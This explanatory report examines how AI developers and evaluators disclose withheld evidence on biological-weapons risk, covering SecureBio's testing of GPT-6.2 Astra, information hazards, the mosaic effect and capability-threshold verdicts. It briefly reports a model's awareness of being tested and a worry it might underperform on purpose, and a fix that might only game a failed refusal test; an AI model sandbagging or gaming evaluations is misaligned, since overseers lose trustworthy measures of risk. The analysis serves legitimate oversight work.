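# Public attestations about withheld evidence on AI and biological weapons risk: how to inform readers without adding to the danger

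## What a public attestation is and why its evidence is withheld

AI developers and outside specialists test new AI models to find out whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. Some of what they learn is too dangerous to publish, and some is kept private by law or for commercial reasons. The public instead gets an attestation, which is a public statement of what the withheld evidence shows, made by a party that has seen it. The verifier is the party that examines the evidence and makes the statement, such as an independent evaluator or a government institute.

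In 2025, several large developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe this in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations. Outsiders who want to judge such a decision depend on what the testers choose to disclose.

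### How testers measure what a model can do

The simplest test is a benchmark, which is a written exam for the model. The Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, with a focus on working out why experiments fail. SecureBio, an organization that evaluates AI models for biological risk, designed it to cover methods that could be used for both research and harm, but to leave out overtly hazardous material. Human specialists take the same exam so that their scores can be compared with the model's, though an expert often answers only some of the questions.

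An exam does not show whether a model can complete a whole job, so testers give the model software tools and a goal and let it work alone through many steps. In one such agent task, ReproBAIT, the model must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper describing it. The score is the share of the original tool's performance that the copy recovers. An OpenAI model from June 2026 recovered 82% on average, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

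Expert red-teaming is looser, with specialists talking to the model at length to find out how much it knows and which dangerous questions it will answer. In April 2026, three SecureBio scientists with doctorates spent about 22 hours doing this with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Experts can notice things that no answer key covers. For example, given a set of samples and a research aim, GPT-5.5 proposed experiments that largely matched a real, then-unpublished study. But the experts' conclusion is a judgment, and other experts might judge differently.

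Unlike these methods, trials with human participants involve the person at the center of the worry, someone without training who has access to a model. Researchers give one group an AI model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and set both the same tasks. The difference in performance is the uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with a stated alternative. The internet-only group's performance is the internet baseline. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) on tasks that took hours. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a longer trial, in which novices worked on laboratory skills in person for eight weeks. The organizers assigned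 access to the models at random and blocked email and messaging apps so that participants couldn't ask friends for help.

All of these results depend on which version of the model the testers had. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train the model to refuse, and they run separate programs, called classifiers, that read the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. For testing, a developer can switch off the classifiers or supply a "railfree" version, which has no trained refusals either. A railfree model lets testers measure ability, because testing the public version only measures what a user could get out of it.

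Developers run many of these tests themselves and publish the results in a document called a system card. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, 2026. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its central biological finding, that both models in the GPT-6.2 family meet OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Independent evaluators such as SecureBio also test models, by arrangement with the developer, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers hacking, not biology, but the set-up is similar. The institute tested with the relevant safeguards off and warned that its results do not describe the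 public version.

### Why part of the evidence stays private

The obvious reason to withhold evidence is that its content is hazardous. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version without guardrails would produce sensitive, non-public ideas about biological threats. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details beyond the testing group. OpenAI explained that publishing specific findings could itself be risky because it might draw attention to harmful insights. The public received only a two-sentence verdict, which *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces. The experts wrote that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggles to combine known concepts into new threats. This is close to a pure attestation, because readers learn the conclusion, the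 number of experts and roughly what they tried, but can't inspect any of the evidence.

Law, by contrast, can prevent evidence from being produced at all. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish such studies, risk breaking national security laws or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore often test harmless proxy tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The withheld evidence then contains no direct answer, and even a verifier with complete access has to infer from the proxy results how much AI would help with a real weapon. Some direct evidence does exist in secret, since governments often classify relevant data, especially data on how states use AI.

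Developers also withhold evidence to protect trade secrets. They keep private much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues accept that developers can have legitimate reasons to limit disclosure about training data, such as protecting intellectual property and security, but add that silence can also conceal bad practice.

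Testers also have to keep their tests usable. If the questions leak onto the internet, a developer may accidentally train its next model on them, and the score then measures memory. SecureBio therefore maintains held-out tasks, which it shares with nobody, and publishes only overall scores, so that no developer can train toward particular questions. For one evaluation, which Turner describes, OpenAI instead collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public.

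These reasons do not deserve equal weight. Danger can justify withholding a finding entirely. Keeping a test valid justifies withholding the questions but hardly justifies withholding the score, and trade secrecy mainly protects the company. If a verifier writes only that details are "sensitive", readers cannot tell whether they were withheld out of caution or because it was convenient.

Withholding evidence considerably limits what the public knows. Bengio and colleagues write that testers report biological and chemical results in varying detail or withhold them entirely. Evaluations also tend to examine one tool at a time, though a real project might involve several AI systems, so it is unclear whether they overstate or understate the risk. Detail can vary even within a single document. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' publications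 with a reporting checklist called STREAM. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a benchmark on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for one on biological risk. The second test is presumably more sensitive, so some of the difference may be justified caution, though it is hard for outsiders to say how much.

### SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a good example because it contains dates, numbers and a finding that led the developer to make a change. SecureBio got access to the model on October 26, 2026 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30. It received updated versions that were candidates for launch on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. SecureBio published its summary on December 2, with a link to the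 full technical report.

A reader can check the last two dates but has to trust SecureBio for the earlier ones. OpenAI also knows those dates and could object if they were wrong, which makes them somewhat more credible. If the earlier dates are right, OpenAI had the outside results before it released the model, while the public got SecureBio's own account fifteen days after the release.

The versions that SecureBio tested shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. One had the biological classifiers switched off, and OpenAI later supplied an updated version of it. Another was railfree and unreleased, and three more had full production safeguards. Readers rely on SecureBio's account, and SecureBio relies on OpenAI to have supplied the versions it said it was supplying. SecureBio acknowledged this in its account of GPT-5.6 Sol, where it described the model it had tested as one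 "stated to be the representative launch candidate".

The first version with classifiers off scored about 61% on the VCT, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. It did about as well on a revised edition of the exam that makes shortcuts harder, which is evidence that it was not exploiting quirks in the questions. The score was roughly three percentage points higher than that of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But the new model did worse than before on two other knowledge tests, and SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed and did not amount to a distinct step up in biological ability. As a partial outside check on that conclusion, Mowshowitz read OpenAI's own biology results and saw a slight decline on the tests for the High level and a little net progress on those for the level above it, Critical.

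SecureBio notes that the 61% excludes every question the model refused to answer, and that it does not measure the help available to users under production safeguards. The figure may also understate the model's ability. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz worries that such a model might underperform on purpose. A reader of the summary cannot rule that out or see which questions the model got right.

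The finding SecureBio ranked as most consequential came from a test of whether models refuse to help users get past the checks that commercial DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request even with classifiers off. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra, also with classifiers off, refused 2.1% of them. After SecureBio reported this in its interim findings, OpenAI provided an updated version, which refused 100%.

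Every version with production safeguards refused all of these requests because the classifiers blocked them, so the public never had a model that refused only 2.1%. The refusals trained into the model itself, which are a second layer of protection, had nearly disappeared on this test. SecureBio argues that this layer matters because people might get around the classifiers, and because a developer might switch them off for trusted customers.

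Outsiders cannot repeat the 2.1% measurement because it was taken on an early version of the model, which OpenAI replaced before launch. They would find it even harder to judge whether OpenAI fixed the underlying problem or only improved the model's performance on the test it had failed. OpenAI knew which test that was, so a perfect score afterwards is consistent with either. SecureBio forbids firms to train on its tests, which makes the narrower fix less likely, but readers have to trust that OpenAI complied.

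The assessment does not measure uplift. SecureBio used knowledge benchmarks, agent tasks, a refusal benchmark and manual assessment by its virology experts. None of these is a trial with people, so a reader cannot learn how much further a novice would get with GPT-6.2 Astra than with a search engine. The obstacle here is time rather than secrecy, since only eighteen days passed between first access and final report, too few for an eight-week trial.

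### Three questions to put to any attestation

The two experts' verdict and SecureBio's refusal figures are both attestations about the same model, but they are useful for very different purposes. Three questions show the difference, and they apply to a score, a threshold verdict or a single sentence of reassurance.

A statement is informative to the extent that its author would have written something else had the evidence been different. The 2.1% figure is informative by this standard because the expectation, based on earlier models, was 100%. "Shows weakness" is less informative because the published verdict does not specify what performance would have counted as strength.

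Attestations differ in whether anyone could later show the verifier to be wrong. Another evaluator with access to the same version of the model could rerun SecureBio's refusal test and get a different number. The experts' verdict can't be refuted in the same way. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra later helped somebody devise a new threat, the experts could fairly reply that they had only described how it did in their own tests.

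The bare verdict gives someone planning harm almost nothing to use. SecureBio gave more of a hint by disclosing that an early version of the model would help with a particular kind of evasion, though by then OpenAI had supplied the updated version and the production safeguards were blocking such requests.

The three aims conflict, but less than one might expect. Naming a task can inform attackers as well as readers. But readers learn a good deal from the dates of access, the number of testers, the state of the safeguards and whether there was a trial with people, and these details hardly help attackers.

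## What a public statement can give away

An attestation normally contains no laboratory method or genetic sequence, but it can still help someone planning harm by showing them where to look. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information, and he sorts such risks by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from detailed material, such as a weapon's blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, when a capable person can work out the details from it. An attention hazard arises when a statement points people planning harm to an idea or tool they had overlooked, even if it was already public.

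Withholding the evidence deals with the data hazard. Idea and attention hazards can remain in a single sentence of the published verdict.

### How a verdict can help an attacker

Someone who doubts that a project is possible may never start it, so learning that it works is useful to them. Bostrom gives the example of the nuclear bomb, where merely demonstrating that one was possible could make others more likely to succeed in copying it. A report that untrained people completed a difficult task with an AI model gives the same kind of encouragement on a smaller scale.

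Attackers also have to choose among countless ways of doing harm, which Bostrom calls a "vast search task". A public statement that names a field shortens that search. One that names a model helps them choose a tool, and is most dangerous if the model has weak safeguards that its developer has not yet fixed.

Some projects stall at one difficult step. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that when a project needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous to release, and that any one piece matters less while many others are missing. An attestation can reveal that a model now supplies the missing piece, even though the attestation itself does not. It can also reveal that a model's safeguards are easy to overcome. Zhang reported that 89.6% of the participants who had access to models gave no indication of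 difficulty in overcoming the safeguards. Attackers can learn from this figure that trying to overcome safeguards is worthwhile, but not which model to try, because the figure pools participants who used several models.

Defenders can also reveal what they fear. Lewis and colleagues describe how Japan took Western powers' public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as evidence that those powers thought the weapons useful, and began a program of its own. An evaluator that tested one field every month and the others once a year would similarly signal that it feared that field most, whatever its results.

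Some definitions of hazardous information are too narrow to cover what an attestation can give away. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a working paper from the research organization RAND (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on information that someone could misuse "with no, or only minor, modification" to pose a significant threat. Hardly any attestation would meet that test, because a verdict doesn't explain how to build anything. But the paper's screening form also includes a question about whether a project is likely to amplify existing hazards, which an attestation can do.

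### How much harm attention does

The best-documented case is al-Qaeda's. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of the group's leaders, wrote to its military chief about chemical and biological weapons. He said the group had become aware of them only because its enemies kept expressing concern that they were simple to make from easily available materials. He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who had held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 to show how little of a biological agent could devastate a city. Lewis and colleagues treat the resulting weapons program as a case of public concern backfiring.

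American warnings may not have started al-Qaeda's biological weapons program. George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, traced the group's interest to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Even if the warnings did start the program, they didn't give al-Qaeda the skill to make it work. The program began with a budget of a few thousand dollars, its first scientist failed to obtain the material he needed, and the group abandoned its laboratory after the US-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001.

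The claim that the weapons were easy to make interested al-Zawahiri more than the claim that they were deadly. A finding of uplift is also a claim about how easy they are to make, so a verifier who writes that a model "makes this simple for anyone" runs a larger risk than one who reports a measured difference between two groups of novices.

The historical record is also lopsided. Historians can sometimes find a weapons program that began after a public warning, but not one that never began because officials kept quiet, or an attack that failed because a warning had led to better defenses. Two or three cases show that attention hazards are real, but they can't be used to estimate how often warnings cause harm.

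People often reply that the general risk is already public. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned publicly that some AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. Former members of the militant group Boko Haram told a researcher that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, though not for biological weapons. One more statement that AI might help with biological weapons seems unlikely to give anyone the idea.

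Bostrom argues that discussing an idea that is already public can still do harm, because each mention makes the idea more prominent. For Lewis and colleagues, the effect of publishing depends on who the attackers are. A few sophisticated attackers probably know the information already, so publishing it helps defenders more. But when attackers are many and unsophisticated, most of them may be unable to work out even an easily rediscovered fact alone. Much of the worry about AI uplift concerns novices, so a verifier should not assume that a malicious reader has worked out everything an expert would.

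The reply therefore works for the general risk but not for particulars. Many people know that models are good at virology, but far fewer know which field the latest model improved in most. Zhang's paper is acceptably general, because its published results are aggregated and omit operational detail. Its impact statement describes the paper as a "barrier-lowering" attention hazard, but defends publication on the ground that hiding the result would leave people who could respond unaware of it.

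### The mosaic effect

Disclosures that are harmless individually, even single sentences, can be revealing when readers combine them. This is called the mosaic effect. *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Pozen, 2005) traces the idea through American secrecy law.

The image of a mosaic comes from a 1970s lawsuit in which 27 people and organizations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued the National Security Agency (NSA) and others for intercepting their international communications. They argued that the agency could safely admit or deny having intercepted their messages, as long as it didn't reveal how. Judge Robb (1978), in *Halkin v. Helms*, called this argument naive. A foreign organization that had been in touch with several of the plaintiffs could work out which circuits the agency was monitoring if it learned whose messages the agency had acquired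 and whose it had not. Robb compared intelligence work to the construction of a mosaic, in which thousands of innocuous pieces show "how the unseen whole must operate". He also quoted a 1972 ruling that an item may look trivial to the uninformed but matter greatly to someone with a broad view.

The same thing can happen with AI evaluations, as an invented example shows. A verifier tests a model in eight fields, A to H. The developer's public policy requires stronger safeguards in any field where the model crosses a capability threshold. Three statements appear over two months:

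1. The verifier announces that the model crossed the threshold in exactly one of the eight fields.
2. The verifier publishes full scores for fields A to E, all of them below the threshold.
3. The developer informs customers that it has strengthened safeguards in fields B, D and G, and nowhere else.

An outsider can learn more by combining these statements than from any one of them, even though each looks safe alone. The count doesn't identify a field, the scores cover only fields where the model did poorly, and the notice to customers could reflect simple precaution in any of the three fields it lists.

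| Statements the outsider has seen | Fields that could have crossed the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G or H |
| 1 and 2 | F, G or H |
| 1 and 3 | B, D or G |
| 2 and 3 | G, or none |
| 1, 2 and 3 | G |

An outsider guessing at random has a one-in-eight chance of being right after the first statement and a one-in-three chance after the second. After the third, the outsider can be certain. Removing the count would protect field G the least, even though it seems the most sensitive of the three statements, because the other two already rule out every other field. Removing either list of fields would leave three candidates.

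Nobody in the example was careless, but the verifier could have checked both of its own statements thoroughly without knowing what the developer was about to tell customers. So a useful check has to cover everything already public and whatever the other parties plan to release.

Governments have faced this problem in their own disclosures. Judge Williams recounts in a court opinion that William Webster, then the FBI's director, described a test called Operation Mosaic in 1982. The test used documents the FBI had released, according to *Operation Mosaic*, Gradecki's (2016) request for the test's records.

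Totals are not always safe either. The Justice Department describes a 1982 case, later appealed, in which a court allowed the US Navy to withhold the total quantities of prescription drugs it supplied to the medical office that serves Congress. The totals included no names, but the court thought that someone who knew what each drug was for could use them to learn details of patients' care. Totals hide individuals best in large groups, so a total across only eight fields offers less protection.

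The mosaic argument is easy to abuse. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts that insignificant facts can become significant together, but observes that the theory is usually used as an argument rather than a description. Pozen found that American agencies had applied it in unfalsifiable ways, and called for closer judicial scrutiny. A verifier has the same temptation, since "the mosaic effect" can justify withholding almost anything. The claim would be more credible if the verifier had privately shown a second reviewer which statements combine and what can be inferred from them.

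### Why a missing report is informative

Withholding a statement can also reveal information. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. His example of suppression backfiring is *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. A verifier can have a similar effect just by publishing good news and withholding bad news.

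Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests produce alarming results for 20 out of 100 models. The verifier never publishes those results. It intends to publish the other 80, but ordinary causes such as legal review delay one in ten of them. Then 28 models have no report, 20 because the results were alarming and 8 because of delays. A reader who knows the verifier's habits and sees no report for a model can raise their estimate of the chance of an alarming result from 20% to about 71% (20 in 28).

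More delays would make a missing report a weaker sign of an alarming result. If ordinary causes held up half of the reassuring reports, 60 models would have no report, and the chance that any one of them had an alarming result would fall to 33%. But readers would also miss 40 reports that were safe to share.

Readers can learn a verifier's habits quickly. SecureBio has published summaries of its tests on successive OpenAI models, so people would notice if none appeared for the next one, and they might misinterpret its absence. The summary on GPT-6.2 Astra came out fifteen days after the model, and a suspicious reader in the second week could have mistaken an ordinary delay for bad news. Nobody could have held SecureBio to account for that impression, because it had made no claim.

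### Schedules, fixed fields and uniform refusal

A fixed schedule takes away the choice of whether to publish. Before testing begins, the verifier promises to report on every model by a set date, whatever the results. Atanda and colleagues apply a similar rule to reviews inside a research center. Every proposal gets an initial hazard assessment. Every approved project then gets a fuller one within eight weeks of starting or by its midpoint, whichever comes first, and another at the end. Because harmless projects are assessed too, an assessment doesn't mark a project as dangerous.

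A report published on schedule can still reveal bad news if the verifier makes it shorter than usual. To guard against this, the verifier can choose the headings and level of detail before seeing any results, and use them in every report. Marking a field "withheld" reveals nothing about the results only if that field is withheld every time.

The RAND framework shows how the level of detail can reveal the result. The research team scores the likelihood and consequences of harm, each from 1 to 5. The center's leadership reviews the scores, with a panel of experts if necessary, and the combined scores guide how much the center publishes. Low-risk work can go ahead without restriction. Intermediate-risk work appears without hazardous parts such as the methodology, and high-risk results go only to selected people who need them. A research center that publishes on many subjects reveals little this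 way, since a paper may lack a method for many reasons. But if a verifier applied the same rule to one AI model after another, readers could infer each model's risk group from how much its report left out. Atanda and colleagues also suggest publishing aggregated statistics on the reviews, which would show how often the center restricts its findings without identifying a project, provided there are enough projects.

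With fixed fields, the verifier must set a level of detail that would be safe even for the worst plausible result, so readers lose details that would have been harmless for most models.

Uniform refusal gives away the least. The CIA developed it in the 1970s, after a leak about a secret project involving the ship *Hughes Glomar Explorer*. OGIS (2024), the US government's ombudsman for freedom-of-information requests, explains that the project's existence was classified, so confirming that records existed would have officially acknowledged it. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that they existed. In *Greenspan vs USA* (2025), a court describes the FBI giving the same kind of answer to a request for records, in a letter explaining that this was its "standard response" and did not mean that records did or did not exist. The method depends on this uniformity, because if the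 FBI denied having records whenever it had none, a refusal would imply that it had some.

This is the worst of the remedies for the public, since readers learn nothing and nobody can show that the verifier is wrong. It also tends to spread. Wagner's *Controlling Discourse, Foreclosing Recourse* describes a response that was meant for extraordinary national security cases but has been used by state and local agencies since 2013, and warns that its growth could make oversight difficult.

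A schedule and fixed fields suit the overall verdict and the conditions of testing, which readers need and attackers can do little with. Uniform refusal suits questions about which field or step caused concern, and the verifier has to refuse even in years when nothing did. In the example with eight fields, the verifier published the reassuring scores for A to E and so revealed that the concern did not come from those fields.

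### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

In 2025, AI developers proposed their own rules through an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the contents of an evaluation among three audiences. Information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it will not create an information or attention hazard.

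| Tier and audience | Tier does not normally depend on the result | Tier may depend on the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The public | Research question; scientific domain; high-level methods; methods and results for public benchmarks; participants' background; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| 2. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | In-depth methods | Full threat models, meaning detailed accounts of how harm could occur; detailed interpretation of results; techniques for enhancing the model |
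| 3. Those who need the information to act, such as the developer | Training data; private datasets | Specific vulnerabilities |

In the public tier, the Forum wants evaluators to publish accuracy scores, the performance of human participants and a general risk level before and after safeguards. For a benchmark, they should include an example question with any hazardous details removed. The Forum is much stricter about weaknesses. It places a finding that some model can be exploited in the second tier, even if neither the model nor the method is named. A specific vulnerability stays in the third tier, at least until it is fixed or a set delay has passed.

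The scheme is weakest where an item's tier depends on the result, because omitting the item can then hint at what the result was. Eight of the eighteen items work this way, and footnotes extend the same flexibility to two more, the exact branch of biology and the participants' background. For example, evaluators should normally name the models they tested, but not when the results reveal an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. If an evaluator who always names the model leaves the name out, readers who know the rule can guess why. The Forum reduces the problem by generally allowing evaluators to name models that are already public, but its guidance on vulnerabilities favors withholding names.

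The Forum also reports that some experts think evaluators should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability than when they find that it has one, particularly if a developer relies on that claim to show that the model is safe. Outsiders can then look for what the evaluator missed. If the ability is absent, the details should also be less useful to an attacker. When a model has crossed a threshold, evaluators might publish little more than the overall risk level.

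It is mostly right to give different amounts of detail for good and bad news, because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. A false alarm can burden a developer and its users with unnecessary safeguards, while false reassurance can leave a dangerous model without enough of them. Readers can infer from the amount of detail whether the news is good or bad. This matters little if the evaluator publishes the overall verdict in either case, but it matters a great deal if the evaluator tries to conceal the verdict by omitting it, because the report's length can still reveal it.

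Claims of danger can be wrong too, and secrecy makes them harder to correct. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who reported in 2013 that they had found a new toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence, which severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the claims that the toxin was new and that existing antitoxins did not neutralize it. An evaluator who reports a dangerous ability can reasonably keep the details from the public, but someone outside the organization should have enough access to find out if the report is wrong.

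## Statements that a capability threshold has or has not been reached

A developer that releases a powerful AI model usually summarizes its biological testing by stating whether the model has reached a capability threshold. This conclusion often determines which safeguards the model gets, but readers can badly misjudge it unless they know how the developer defined the threshold and how often its tests would miss a model that had crossed it.

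### From definition to verdict

To decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a developer needs a written definition of the threshold, evidence, and a rule for judging whether the evidence meets the definition. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates the process.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns known weapons. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that a well-resourced team would otherwise need from a few world-leading specialists.

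Much of the evidence on CB-2 came from people working with the model. Specialists used a version without safeguards and rated its help from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a third gave it 0, and no specialist gave it a 4.

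In a separate exercise, biologists with doctorates worked with specialists in language models to plan a defense against a hypothetical crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

Anthropic used judgment rather than a formula to decide whether these results meant that a threshold had been crossed. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, because the model produced few novel ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and often made mistakes that only an expert would catch. For CB-1, it wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier, less capable models as having passed it.

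The CB-1 verdict is a version of "cannot be ruled out", the third possible answer after "reached" and "not reached". OpenAI likewise announced in 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

### How the developers' thresholds compare

OpenAI's High threshold resembles CB-1. In July 2025 OpenAI defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines the next level up, Critical, as covering models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole process without human intervention.

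Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, defines its thresholds by consequences. A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if the help it gives to people with low to medium resources leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind also sets lower alert thresholds to get a warning before a model reaches the main ones.

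These differences matter when a reader compares companies. A model could cross OpenAI's Critical threshold by making an expert much more capable, yet stay under CB-2 because it could not replace an expert. Google DeepMind's level depends on expected harm, which depends partly on how many people would attempt an attack, so a model could reach that level because more people would attempt one.

In their latest verdicts, Anthropic and OpenAI both place models above the lower threshold, and neither has announced that a model has crossed the upper one. In November 2026, OpenAI placed both GPT-6.2 models at High, and Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

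### The precautionary verdicts of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had reserved for models that could give people with basic technical training serious help with biological weapons. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could do this, but according to a summary of the model's *System card*, the company could not rule it out.

OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a web browser and run code. It treated the model as High in biology while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. In August, OpenAI also treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High. Google DeepMind reported the same month that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached the alert threshold for weapons of this kind.

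False reassurance is a worse mistake than a false alarm, so there is a good case for acting without proof that a model has reached the threshold. Proof might also take months of trials, and by then many people would be using the model.

The drawback for readers is that a precautionary verdict can hardly be proved wrong. If Opus 4 turned out to be harmless, Anthropic could reply that it had only been careful. Outsiders can, at least in principle, check whether the developer did what it promised, and the record on that is mixed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the lapse, which nobody could have learned of from the verdict on Opus 4.

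More than a year later, Anthropic was still, as a precaution, treating its models as over the lower threshold without being sure that they were. The company explains in its system card that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. That is a sensible use of its time, but it means the public may never learn whether the models had crossed the threshold.

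### What a yes-or-no verdict is worth

How much a verdict should change a reader's mind depends on the sensitivity and specificity of the testing. Sensitivity is the share of models over the threshold that testers report as having reached it, and specificity is the share of models under the threshold that they report as not having reached it. Readers need at least a rough idea of both, although nobody can measure either directly, because that would take a collection of models whose true status was already known.

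Suppose a reader thinks a new model has a 30% chance of being over the threshold. This is like drawing one model at random from 100, of which 30 are over the threshold and 70 are under it. With a specificity of 0.9, testers would correctly clear 63 of the 70.

If the sensitivity is also 0.9, they miss 3 of the 30 dangerous models. They then clear 66 models, 3 of them wrongly, so a "not reached" verdict lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 30% to about 5%. If the sensitivity is only 0.6, they miss 12 of the 30. They then clear 75 models, 12 of them wrongly, and the chance falls only to 16%.

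In general, if p is the reader's prior chance, the chance that remains after a "not reached" verdict is

p × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity].

If testers count every doubtful model as over the threshold, they will miss fewer dangerous models but raise more false alarms. The last row of the table applies the same method to this precautionary rule, using invented figures.

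| Testing (all figures invented) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance after "not reached" | Chance after "reached" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5% | 79% |
| Weak | 0.6 | 0.9 | 16% | 72% |
| Precautionary | 0.97 | 0.6 | 2% | 51% |

A negative result reads the same in a system card whether the test was strong or weak. Unless the developer discloses what determines the test's sensitivity, mainly how hard the testers tried, a reader can't tell whether the remaining chance that the model has reached the threshold is one in twenty or one in six. The prior matters just as much. A reader who starts at 60%, perhaps because the previous model came close, is still at 40% after a negative result on the weak test.

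Under the precautionary rule, "reached" is about as likely to be wrong as right, while "not reached" is stronger evidence than under either of the other rules. Readers therefore need to know how a developer handles doubt, and Anthropic handles it differently at its two thresholds. When in doubt about CB-1, it treats the model as having reached the threshold. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it decided that the model was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added extra safeguards anyway and kept them for Mythos 5.1. These safeguards protect the public about as well as a precautionary verdict would, but "not reached" is weaker evidence about CB-2 than it would be from a developer that treated doubtful cases as having reached the threshold.

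### Why developers use verdicts anyway

A verdict has advantages over a longer report because it gives attackers little to use and commits the developer to act. A test score alone, such as 61% on a virology exam, carries no such commitment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra had met the Critical threshold for hacking, and that the company had therefore significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

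The commitment can also have legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes this law and assesses twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They cover only written policies, which may differ from what companies do, and some companies have since revised theirs.

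### Vague definitions

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" that the companies had not defined in measurable terms.

In Anthropic's evidence on CB-2, general biologists using Mythos 5.1 produced plans that graders struggled to distinguish from specialists' plans. Anthropic agreed that in this scenario the biologists had largely overcome the gap in expertise, but it did not call this functional substitution, because specialists still noticed technical details that the model had missed. The definition would also have allowed Anthropic to conclude that it was functional substitution.

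Mythos 5.2, the next model, did better. Graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz accepted that this was not enough to cross CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not explained how high the number would have to be. MCNAIR, which independently reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, observed that the verdict on that model depended mostly on its failures of judgment and ideation in exercises with human testers.

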